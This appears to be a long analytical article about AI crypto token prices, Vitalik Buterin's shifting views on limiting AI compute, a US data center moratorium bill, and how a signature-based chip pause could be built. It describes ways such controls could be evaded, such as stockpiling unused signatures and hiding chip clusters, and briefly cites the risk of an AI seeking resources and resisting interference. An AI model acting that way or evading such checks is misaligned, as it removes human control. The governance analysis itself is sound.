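|---|---|---|
| October 20 | Worldwide fall in AI shares | Above $81,000 |
| October 30 | Binance confirms the theft | Below $77,000 |
| November 4 | Rally after the election | About $80,200 |
| November 5 | AI stock crash | About $75,900 |

The last price comes from the display beside Jones's article, which also showed a one-day loss of 5.31%. The November 4 price is calculated from those two numbers ($75,922 ÷ 0.9469), so both prices depend on the display dating from the day of publication.

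If the theft did push prices down, Bitcoin recovered most of its loss within days, then fell slightly further when AI shares crashed. This suggests that the stock crash had the more lasting effect, at least on Bitcoin. Altcoins may have recovered less from the theft, and Bitcoin was also falling for reasons that no single event explains. AI worries probably caused much of the fall, but largely by making investors sell risky assets in general.

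Selling continued after the 30 days ended. TAO lost 10.9% in a single day in mid-November. In *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*, Brooks (2026) attributed the drop to Bitcoin's weakness, forced selling across the market and a declining appetite for AI investments. He described TAO as a high-beta coin, which would be expected to fall more than Bitcoin. He did not think a problem at Bittensor was the likely cause.

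### Did Buterin's remark move prices?

There is no sign that Buterin's remark caused the fall. AI crypto tokens had already fallen 29.7% when Francis published, and if the remark had moved a $25 billion market before then, there would probably be more public record of it.

The hour when Buterin spoke is unknown, so nobody can check whether AI tokens then fell relative to other altcoins. The next large recorded move is TAO's 10.9% fall a week after the article, which Brooks could explain by market-wide causes alone. Buterin's words might have moved a few traders, but he could hardly have caused a fall that Solana and Dogecoin shared, in a month that included a stock market crash and crypto's largest theft.

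### Was it a bubble?

A bubble forms when people pay far more for an asset than its likely income or usefulness justifies, because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. It deflates when they stop expecting to. A fall in price doesn't by itself show that there was a bubble, since prices also fall when an asset's prospects get worse.

Large falls are also common in this market. Altcoins often have an annual volatility of around 100%, or a typical monthly move of about 29% (100% ÷ √12). Under the usual simple model of prices, such a coin would fall by 29.7% or more in about one month in nine. Comparing the tokens' prices with the projects' fees, customer use and earlier peaks would give better evidence of whether this was a bubble deflating.

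If investors want a 15% annual return and expect the fee income that benefits token holders to grow 5% a year forever, a standard formula values the tokens at the first year's income divided by the difference between the two rates. A total value of $25 billion therefore requires $2.5 billion of income a year ($25 billion × 0.10). But most of what customers pay has to go to the people who supply the chips and do the work. If holders benefit from a fifth of it, customers would need to spend $12.5 billion a year. That is nearly a fifth of the $66 billion that Gartner expects customers worldwide to spend in 2027 on the kind of rented AI computing that neoclouds sell. Nothing indicates that the token projects had sales close to that, so their value rested on expectations of enormous growth.

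High usage can be misleading, because a network that pays people in new coins can attract thousands of chips and report a lot of activity without having many customers. At an illustrative price of $300, Bittensor's 3,600 new TAO a day would be worth about $394 million a year, enough to attract a lot of work whether or not anyone outside the network wants the results. The new coins also add about an eighth to the supply in the first year after the network cut its issuance in late 2025, so holders who don't stake own a shrinking share. Payments from outside customers that continued after these rewards declined would be evidence of real demand.

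Much of any bubble seems to have deflated long before November. By common counts, AI tokens were worth well over $50 billion around the start of 2025 and $25 billion in September 2026, at most about half their earlier peak. They were rising again by then. CoinMarketCap reported a one-day gain of 4.7%, or about $1.1 billion, while Bitcoin and Ether barely moved. It is hard to see how the projects' long-term income could have improved that much overnight. The autumn fall may have reversed some of this enthusiasm, but it was smaller in dollars than the tokens' earlier fall from their peak.

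A believer in these projects could accept all of this and still deny that there was a bubble. If Bittensor and its rivals together have a 5% chance of becoming worth $500 billion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, then $25 billion is a fair price today, however little they earn now. If bad news reduces that chance to 3.5%, the fair price falls by 30%, which is almost exactly how far the tokens fell. This argument is hard to refute because nobody can observe the 5%. But it can justify almost any price, so buyers can't use it to tell whether they have paid too much.

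A bubble is the more likely explanation because the link between fees and price is weak. The pattern of the fall is weaker evidence for an AI bubble than Francis's question about one popping might suggest. If an AI bubble had burst on its own, AI tokens should have fallen much further than comparable coins, but the gap was probably only a few points. Altcoins in general may also have been overpriced, in which case AI tokens were part of a larger bubble that had little to do with AI.

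### Would scarcer data centers help scattered chips?

Render and similar projects rent out chips in homes, offices and smaller data centers. People in crypto call them decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN. Their supporters could welcome opposition to large data centers, because customers who can't get computing power from a large company may look for it elsewhere.

This argument is strongest where the obstacle is local permission. A home computer with one powerful graphics chip might draw half a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them across thousands of addresses would use only 5 megawatts, a fifth of the limit some Ohio towns set. No town has to approve them, and the chips already exist. Shortages of memory and power equipment would make new chips more expensive to install and existing ones therefore more valuable to rent.

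A shortage could raise a network's revenue considerably. For example, a network with 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour and are busy half the time takes in about $88 million a year. If a shortage raised the price to $2.50 and kept the chips busy 70% of the time, the network would take in $153 million, or 75% more.

But companies may also build fewer data centers because customers want less AI than they expected. Large cloud companies then have spare chips, and struggling neoclouds cut their prices to keep paying their lenders. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, a new owner can buy its chips cheaply and rent them out for little more than the cost of electricity. If the price in the example falls to $1.20 and the chips are busy 40% of the time, the network takes in $42 million, less than half as much as before.

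Scattered chips are also an imperfect replacement for data centers. A customer may need hundreds of chips with very fast connections between them, or may not want to send private data to a stranger's computer. Training the largest models this way is even harder. The networks are better suited to work that divides into small independent jobs, such as rendering the frames of a film or running an open-weight model small enough for a single chip. Some of the networks' chips are in ordinary data centers, where the same electricity prices and local rules apply.

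A moratorium that makes computing power scarce while demand is strong should therefore help these projects, but a collapse in demand should hurt them. In autumn 2026 investors feared both. Local bans take years to affect the supply of computing power, while frightened investors can sell a token within seconds, so a slowdown could ruin a token's price long before it brought the project new customers. Even if customers came, the chip owners would collect the extra rent, and token holders would benefit only if the network's rules turned enough of it into demand for the token.

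## What had Buterin said earlier about limiting AI computing power?

Buterin had opposed a rush to build enormous AI data centers since at least May 2024, and the remark reported in November 2026 was consistent with that position. His view of the remedy had changed, however. In 2023 he mainly wanted to speed up protective technology. In January 2025 he proposed an emergency cut in the world's computing power, and by late February 2026 he was open to restricting the supply of AI hardware before any emergency.

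### The case for d/acc in 2023

Buterin introduced d/acc in his essay "My techno-optimism", where he called the cost of delaying technology by even a decade "incredibly high". His main example was life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century that the world wars look like brief dips on the chart. He also thought that slowing even one industry was risky, because industries depend on one another.

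He made an exception for AI because he saw it as a new type of mind that could overtake human abilities. An AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself from people who might interfere, and a sufficiently capable one could wipe them out. He also feared what a few people could do with an obedient AI. Dictators need soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. A dictator with robots in the army and AI analysing surveillance footage could manage without them.

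One common proposal is to let a single, well-run organization build the most powerful AI on everyone's behalf. Buterin asked his followers on three social platforms whether they would prefer that or a ten-year delay for everyone, with separate polls for a company, a government and an international body. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small, and Buterin's followers are probably more suspicious of central power than most people. But the results led him to ask whether a ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few developers, if governments also required that all permitted models be open source.

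He only raised that as a question, and the essay contains no plan to limit chips or data centers. He also gave a reason to doubt that limits could last, writing that someone would eventually build superintelligent AI unless a world government could catch every small group working with a few graphics chips.

He also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's community had to work deliberately to stop any one program from running most of the network, and to bring the share of the largest, Prysm, down from above 70% to under 45%. If AI systems could improve themselves, the leading one might pull so far ahead that nobody would have time to restore the balance.

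d/acc was his alternative. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and his examples of protective technology include better indoor air, fast vaccines, secure software and tools for spotting false information. If clean air stops an epidemic, the government doesn't have to order people to stay at home. He also wanted AI tools that strengthen human thinking, eventually through direct connections to the brain, instead of AI that works independently.

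### "No $7T server farms plz"

By May 2024 Buterin was objecting to the scale of AI construction. He wrote that superintelligent AI is "very risky" and that people should "push against" anyone who rushes into it, and added "No $7T server farms plz", according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly hoped to raise that amount to make AI chips. It is about as much as Gartner later expected the whole industry to spend on AI infrastructure through 2030.

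In the same post, Buterin supported stricter rules for "large" models than for "small" ones. He considered a model with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) too large for consumer hardware, but he ran models with 70 billion parameters himself. The difference is mostly memory. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the smaller model needs about 35 gigabytes and the larger one about 203. An expensive personal computer could hold the smaller model but not the larger one.

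Buterin worried that many proposed rules would eventually treat every model as large, because a fixed limit covers more models as ordinary computers improve. He wanted people to have open models on their own machines so that a few companies' servers would not end up handling most human thought. He considered such models a smaller danger to the world than AI under corporate or military control. His objection to giant server farms was partly about who would own AI, and building them more slowly would not remove that concern if the same few companies still owned everything.

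### Limits on hardware in January 2025

Buterin thought the strongest reply to his 2023 essay came from AI safety researchers. They agreed that defensive technology would be a good plan if the world had 50 years, but argued that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that he had offered only a vague appeal not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. He tried to give a better answer in "d/acc: one year later", which also appeared in translation as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025).

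Buterin was still cautious about regulation in the essay. California legislators had proposed safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He thought such a threshold would soon be outdated, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a strong model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

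His first choice was therefore legal liability, under which people could sue over harm that AI causes. He preferred to hold users liable but also saw a case for including the companies that build or supply the models. He suggested including the owners of computers that an AI takes over during an attack as well, which would give them a reason to secure their machines.

Buterin would choose a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The world would set up a way to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical time, "to buy more time for humanity to prepare", as Windows Central quoted him. AI chips might, for example, need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. He thought a year of work with wartime urgency could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

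Buterin described the plan as a 90% to 99% cut in compute, or a 10- to 100-fold reduction. He chose hardware because the quality of AI had depended heavily on compute through several generations of models. DeepSeek complicates his argument, because a limit on hardware may also go out of date if a clever team can train a strong model with little compute. He partly allowed for this by saying that compute matters most in the early versions of a new kind of AI.

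He also did not expect hardware limits to work for long. He estimated that a laptop might do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He wanted people to use those five years to build the defenses that d/acc calls for, such as more secure software and better protection against engineered diseases.

In the essay, Buterin also argued against slowing technology in general. He wrote that delay is extremely harmful and that stagnation is unstable in a free world, because those who find ways around restrictions gain an advantage. He accepted that slowing down can work for a while in particular fields, as it has with the spread of nuclear weapons. He disliked plans for the United States to race ahead and then impose limits on China. If limits were necessary, he wanted them to apply equally to everyone.

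One critic called the proposed pause naive because nobody would enforce it with military power. Coinlive reported that Buterin agreed the task was daunting but answered that nearly every plan for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult.

### What Sanders proposed and what Buterin answered

On December 16, 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont posted a video on X calling for a halt to building data centers that power what he described as an "unregulated sprint" to develop AI. He wanted to "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to Tom's Hardware. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, wrote that Sanders was likely the first member of Congress to support a national moratorium.

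Sanders warned that AI and robots could eliminate millions of jobs, that the richest people were driving the investment, and that lonely children were turning to AI for emotional support. He said little about the machines. He presented the moratorium as something to do "for a start", according to Converge Digest. He did not yet have a bill, so nobody knew which buildings the moratorium would cover or when it would end.

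Buterin replied on X the next day. Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres* (2025) presented his answer as a refusal. The opening of his post, which energys@Brenda (2026) reproduced in *Vitalik*, reads differently. It begins "argument for: slowdown gud", with "good" misspelled in the usual internet style, and continues with "argument against". With energys@Brenda's paraphrase of the remainder, his answer comes to this:

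| For Sanders's moratorium | Against it |
|---|---|
| Slowing down is good | A "pause button" for a more critical moment would be more useful |
| It starts a discussion about treating very large clusters of chips differently from consumer hardware | Developers could easily get around it |

Buterin gave two arguments for the moratorium and two against it, and neither endorsed nor rejected it. He agreed with Sanders that AI should slow down, but he doubted that a moratorium would slow it much and thought the effort might achieve more elsewhere. The pause button is an argument against the moratorium only if people have to choose between them. A government could restrict new data centers now and also require new chips to have the controls that an emergency cut would need.

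The headlines seem to come from one article. In *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Basu (2025) treated the pause button as Buterin's conclusion and wrote that he preferred it to slowing AI development now. This leaves out the first thing he said in favor of the moratorium. The article's summary also says that limits on large facilities could hurt smaller, decentralized projects, while its main text says nearly the opposite, that such limits could slow AI more safely without holding smaller projects back.

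The main text is much more plausible. Buterin had wanted separate treatment for large and small AI since at least 2024, and energys@Brenda reported that he expected the distinction to help decentralized AI. Inshorts repeated the summary's version and credited Stocktwits, which published Basu's article. Someone who read only these headlines and then Coinspeaker's in November 2026 would reasonably conclude that he had reversed himself.

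### One minute of autonomy

On December 29, twelve days after answering Sanders, Buterin suggested limiting the autonomy of AI systems rather than the number of chips. He advised anyone founding an AI lab to adopt a binding charter that commits it to tools for augmenting people, and to build nothing that can act by itself for more than one minute, Blockchain.News reported in *Vitalik Buterin Urges AI Labs to Cap Autonomy at 1 Minute* (2025).

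Under that rule, an AI coding assistant could suggest a few lines of code and wait for approval, but it could not work alone for an afternoon and produce a finished program. The one-minute limit is arbitrary, and a fast AI can do a lot in that time. But the user would have to keep checking the work, and could correct a mistake before the AI had built much on it.

MEXC's *Vitalik* (2025) carried a news agency's report that Buterin would give founders this advice even if every worry about AI safety proved unfounded. According to Coinlive, his reason was that too many companies were already pursuing fully autonomous superintelligence, while few were building what he compared to exoskeletons for the brain. He wanted such tools to be as open source as possible. The advice, which was not a proposal for a law, continues the preference he expressed in 2023 for AI that strengthens human thinking.

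Buterin returned to the subject on February 19, 2026, after a developer known as Sigil described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself without a human owner, and called it a step toward "Web 4.0". "Bro, this is wrong," Buterin replied, in a post that ForkLog quoted. He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", meaning that more happens before a person can see the result and respond. He thought such agents currently produced worthless content, and that once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, the same approach would increase the risk of irreversible harm to people.

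These posts are hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for AI agents in Hong Kong in November 2026, when he imagined them searching public offers and paying for services. An agent that finds an offer and asks its owner before paying could stay within the one-minute limit, but one that trades all day could not. He did not explain which kinds of agents he would accept.

Also in February, Buterin posted an argument against treating AI as a sprint. According to Unchained's summary, he complained that this view encourages reckless speed over careful design. He wanted developers to concentrate on privacy, transparency and human control instead of ever-larger models. He did not ask governments to limit data centers there, but people who took his advice would need fewer of them, since a race to train the largest model is a major reason to build them.

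### The post on "anti-data-center populism"

The earlier statement most similar to Buterin's November remark was his post about what he called "anti-data-center populism", the growing popular opposition to data centers. Coinlive reported on the post without giving its date, but the report was online by February 26, 2026. Buterin probably wrote the post after his reply to Sanders, when the opposition had become a national subject, but he may have written it earlier.

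Buterin was open to the movement. He thought limiting the supply of industrial-grade chips might be a workable, "non-dystopian" way to delay artificial general intelligence. Researchers he had spoken to thought reducing large-scale computing infrastructure might lengthen the time needed to develop it. Coinlive's account doesn't name the researchers or give the length of the delay.

Buterin's January 2025 essay helps explain the word "non-dystopian." In it, he worried that strict control of AI would lead governments to put spy chips in laptops or force small countries to obey. Industrial hardware is much easier to control because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore leave personal computers alone.

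He then estimated that a 10- to 100-fold cut in compute was feasible in a "static world", where chips stop improving. Compared with a future in which chip design keeps advancing, the reduction could be 100- to 10,000-fold. These ranges are consistent if better chips would otherwise have multiplied compute by another 10 to 100 times (10 × 10 = 100, and 100 × 100 = 10,000). If compute tripled every year, 10-fold growth would take a little over two years and 100-fold growth a little over four.

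The first range is the same as the 90–99% cut in his emergency plan. A ban on new data centers could not achieve it alone, because existing ones would keep running with as much compute as before. To get a 10-fold cut in a static world, governments would have to take most industrial AI chips out of use, or stop companies from replacing them and wait years for them to wear out. Most of the reduction in the larger range would come from preventing future growth. A halt to construction could prevent some of that growth, although companies could still put better chips into their existing buildings.

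Buterin also expected little from campaigns that only kept data centers out of densely populated areas. If a suburb refuses a site for 100,000 chips, the developer can install them in a remote county with a power line. The suburb avoids the noise and the strain on its electricity supply, but the world has just as much compute once the new site opens. To delay AI, the movement would have to oppose the growth of computing power, not just where data centers are built. Buterin still saw some value in an imperfect beginning, because any major change needs a "first step".

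This was a bigger commitment than his January 2025 proposal, under which governments could prepare an emergency cut and never use it. He had argued that merely having that ability would do developers little harm. Restricting the supply of hardware would cost developers money from the beginning, even if no emergency ever came. By late February 2026 he was open to such restrictions but had not endorsed them.

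### From Sanders's video to a bill

The moratorium on new data centers gained support quickly. Campaign groups had demanded one before Bernie Sanders did, and progressive House members such as Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal later joined him, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office. When Denver's mayor announced a local moratorium on February 23, 2026, Sanders said in a statement from his Senate office that people had called his idea "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months earlier, but "not anymore."

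On March 25, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would pause new data centers until national safeguards protected workers, consumers and the environment, as Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. The federal government would also have to pass rules to ensure that AI is safe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The pause would therefore have no fixed end and could last for years if Congress could not agree on the rules.

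Sanders's reasons had also become more like Buterin's. In December he had talked mostly about jobs, wealth and children. By March he had posted a video of experts discussing how AI could lead to human extinction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from his Senate office, described the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

The bill would address some of Buterin's objections. A national halt would prevent a developer from moving a project from Denver to Texas. The bill's export ban could also make it harder to move the work abroad if it kept chips out of foreign data centers. But the halt would not shut down existing data centers, so it could not replace his pause button. A developer could also still build in another country with chips made outside the United States.

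There was still no national moratorium in November 2026. By then voters had sought local and state halts, which were easier to win but left developers more places to build.

### A new emphasis, but an old view

Buterin's support for slowing the data center race in November 2026 was consistent with everything he had written about giant AI facilities since May 2024. The closest match is his post on anti-data-center populism, in which he considered both the popular movement and the idea of delaying AI by limiting hardware. His late November essay, in which he criticised safety-minded companies for racing, also fits this view.

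His emphasis changed at least eight months before the election. In January 2025 he treated hardware limits as an emergency measure, second to liability. In December he called a slowdown good in itself but preferred the pause button to a moratorium. By late February 2026 he was considering a lasting restriction on industrial chips. He may have come to think the critical moment was closer, or he may simply have seen a political opportunity, as millions of people who had never heard of d/acc were suddenly opposing the kind of facility he had objected to since 2024.

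The election results also suited his argument better than a series of suburban bans would have. The incoming governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had promised statewide pauses, which would include the rural areas where developers might otherwise go. His doubts from December and February would still apply, because a statewide pause still restricts sites, and companies could send their chips to other states or abroad. But he could, without contradicting himself, see such a pause as the first step he had mentioned.

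## How would his proposed emergency cut in computing power work?

Under Buterin's proposal, AI machines in data centers would run only while several international bodies kept renewing their permission. In an emergency, the bodies would stop renewing it. By late 2026, engineers knew how to check roughly where a chip was and had detailed designs for switching one off, but nobody had built the system he described. Better engineering would not settle who should control the renewals or what would happen during a shutdown to people who depend on AI services.

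### From registration to a weekly signature

Buterin sketched two versions of the emergency cut in *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025). In the simpler one, which he took from other people's proposals, owners register their AI hardware and let someone verify its location, so that governments know whom to order to switch it off. But as Buterin expected, a government could exempt its own armed forces from such an order.

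The more advanced version puts the control into the hardware. New industrial-scale AI machines, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that lets them keep running only if they receive three signatures every week. The signatures would come from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The weekly routine might look like this:

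1. The manufacturer builds the three bodies' public keys into each trusted chip.
2. Every week, each body signs and publishes the same short message, in effect "AI hardware may run for another week".
3. Data center operators download the signatures and pass them to their machines.
4. Each trusted chip checks all three. If one is missing, the machine stops when the current week ends.

A body triggers the cut by withholding its signature. This is more reliable than sending a command to stop. As Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, nobody can be sure of getting an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and offline.

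The permission is all or nothing because the message doesn't name any machine. A signature that kept an army's cluster running would also work for everyone else's. Buterin suggested that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, so that the bodies couldn't secretly pass them to a favored user. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

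Inspectors would visit data centers at random to check that the machines contained the trusted chip. Buterin saw the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist extending the scheme to their laptops.

He wanted a pause of one to two years, but nothing in the signature scheme would end it after that time. The machines would need all three signatures to restart, so any one of the three bodies could prolong the pause by withholding its signature.

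### A 95% cut and a cluster of 100,000 chips

Buterin's 90–99% cut refers to the world's total computing power. In a 95% cut, a company with a cluster of 100,000 chips that have his feature would lose the use of all 100,000, not 95,000. If machines with the feature supplied 95% of the world's computing power, stopping them would cut the total by 95%. The remaining 5% would come from consumer devices, older machines and other hardware the scheme didn't cover.

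A 95% cut to the cluster itself would need a different kind of license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that act as temporary passwords, each unlocking a set amount of calculation. When the license runs out, the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, mentions a scheme that leaves an unlicensed chip with 1% of its performance. If the scheme left 5% instead, the 100,000 chips would do the work of 5,000.

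Running 5,000 chips at full speed would still be useful. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight chips and can serve 200 people at once. The full cluster could serve 2.5 million people, and 5,000 chips could serve 125,000. The operator would probably have to close a public chatbot but could keep a service for hospitals. If every chip ran at 5% speed instead, a ten-second answer would take more than three minutes. A 90-day training run would take almost five years, so it would not finish during the pause.

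Phones, laptops and gaming computers would work as before under either scheme. Their owners could still run open-weight models that fit in memory, such as the 70-billion-parameter ones Buterin used. An app that sends users' questions to a data center would still open but would get no answers. Email and ordinary websites mostly run on general-purpose processors, which the scheme would not affect.

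Someone could try to exploit this by buying thousands of gaming cards. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models were far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can train models that large.

### How far the engineering had come by 2026

Perrigo's TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) is about a small group of engineers whose technology could make a slowdown possible. The published designs in this field range from working systems to ideas without a prototype.

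Location checks are close to practical use. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometers away, allowing for the round trip. A chip in Shanghai, about 12,000 kilometers from Washington, would need at least 80 milliseconds to answer a server there. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

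In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

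The bill would be a modest step toward Buterin's registry. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so the bill would not cover a cluster that stays in Texas. The bill gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be as simple as periodic audits. Rehman objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move chips beforehand. In early December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had cleared three chip-export bills to be added to the annual defense bill. The most prominent would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so unlike Buterin's button, it would restrict only one side.

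Off-switches inside chips are further from being ready. Petrie's design scatters thousands of small security circuits across each AI chip, and each circuit controls a simple operation the chip needs. The circuit holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid license arrives and falls with each calculation. It blocks the operation when the allowance is zero. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

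In Petrie's design, each circuit generates a fresh random number, and a license works only for that number. This prevents anyone from reusing an old license, but it also lets the issuer approve one chip and refuse the next. Buterin's shared signature would prevent the issuer from choosing between chips, but each chip would then need another way to check that the signature is recent. Otherwise an owner could leave machines in storage for a year, save the 52 weekly signatures they never used, and use those signatures to run the machines during a pause. A tamper-proof clock would solve this, but it would be another part to protect.

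Ansari classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development. He gave his lowest rating, speculative, to a scheme similar to Buterin's, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. That scheme had no prototype, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys or what to do when a signatory fails to respond. He cited an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If chip companies had started when he published in April 2026, the button would be ready between late 2031 and spring 2034.

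No chip is likely to withstand a government laboratory that can take it apart. But Ansari argues that such attacks are too laborious to repeat on thousands of chips, so designers should aim to make tampering detectable afterwards, as nuclear inspectors do. Buterin's plan can also tolerate some cheating, because it aims to cut computing power by 90–99%, not 100%.

### Checking what a data center is computing

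An all-or-nothing button doesn't require anyone to know what a cluster is doing, since a stopped chip computes nothing. Governments would need to know if they wanted to stop training while letting AI services continue. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that this is hard because inspectors in a data center would find no physical trace that separates a permitted calculation from a prohibited one.

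One method is to watch power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 sites were secretly training and the software misjudged 5% of both the training sites and the others, it would flag nine or ten sites that were training and about 50 that weren't.

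Another method is to require the operator to declare its work, then check the declaration by rerunning a sample elsewhere. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this needs a data center that all sides trust not to leak secrets, and rivals will struggle to agree on one. The paper describes verification as difficult overall.

The hardware could also certify what it runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the operator declares whether a job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where the model and its data sit in memory. Security features in the chips then record what actually runs. A compromised chip could still exchange data without recording it. In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne called the existing technologies a patchwork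 and proposed extending them to whole data centers and adding security cameras that reveal tampering.

### Chips already sold

Buterin proposed adding the trusted chip to new hardware during production, so the AI chips already in use would run without the signatures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a worldwide count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but had identified the buildings that house only 15%. Hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, had no known owner.

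A software update could bring some of these chips into the scheme. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie estimated that chips with common security features, apparently including the H100, could support licensing within a year through new firmware, the basic software built into a device. He later warned that a physical attack on a single weak point might defeat licensing done this way. For known sites, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting the power to the whole building as a cruder fallback.

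Neither works on a cluster that nobody can find. Satellites reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of the same research, suggests that a pause is enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more chips than that, though deliberate concealment could hide larger clusters.

Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a pause, is more confident. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, he reports his team's estimate that governments could locate and control over 99.9% of existing chips. The two estimates are compatible, because governments can demand sales records and search buildings, while Epoch AI relied largely on public information. But 0.1% of 20.2 million is about 20,000 chips. These would hardly matter to Buterin's plan if they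 were scattered among many owners, but if they were in one hidden cluster, they might be the most powerful AI system still running.

### States that refuse

The supply chain gives supporters of a pause some power over reluctant countries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If these companies refused to supply AI chips without the trusted chip, a country that imports its chips would have to accept it or go without. *AI breakout time* adds that the sale of a $400 million machine is much easier to trace than the sale of a $40,000 chip.

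This pressure works poorly on the two countries that matter most. The United States is home to Nvidia, and President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. China is building its own chip industry, and the experts Ansari cites disagree about whether independence is years or decades away. A few companies' control over chip supply might fade before the button is ready. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one side alone doesn't work, and looks for ways the two countries could check on each other.

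Buterin's answer is to limit everyone equally, which should be easier to accept than limits that one rival imposes on another, but the objection to foreign control remains. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with each country's consent and can't switch off a reactor from abroad. Buterin would give three outside bodies roughly that power to switch off AI remotely.

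### Who holds the keys

Because the machines need all three signatures, any one body can stop them, and could threaten to do so unless it got something in return. The all-or-nothing rule limits this threat, because the body could not stop an enemy's machines without also stopping its friends'. But a country with few AI data centers would lose much less from a shutdown than the United States would, and might be tempted to use its influence over one of the bodies.

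Accidental stops may be more likely than blackmail. If each of the three bodies independently fails to sign in one week out of 1,000, the chance of at least one missed signature in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce the yearly chance of an accidental stop to about one in 6,400, but stopping AI in a real emergency would then require two bodies to agree instead of one acting alone.

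Petrie suggests backup channels such as satellites, copies of the keys in several places, and licenses that last long enough for people to repair a broken connection. He also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that a thief couldn't unlock them all. Separate keys would weaken Buterin's protection against favoritism, since the bodies could renew one batch's licenses and let another's expire.

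### The services that would stop

An actual pause would do a lot of harm, which Buterin's essay doesn't estimate. Businesses that had replaced staff or older software with AI would lose access to it within a week. So would security teams that use AI to find weaknesses in their systems, while attackers could keep running open-weight models at home.

Krueger proposes a way to avoid most of this. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips that can only run approved models. Existing services could continue, but developers would lose the means to train stronger models. This is less disruptive than Buterin's button, but it requires someone to approve models and to replace the world's AI chips.

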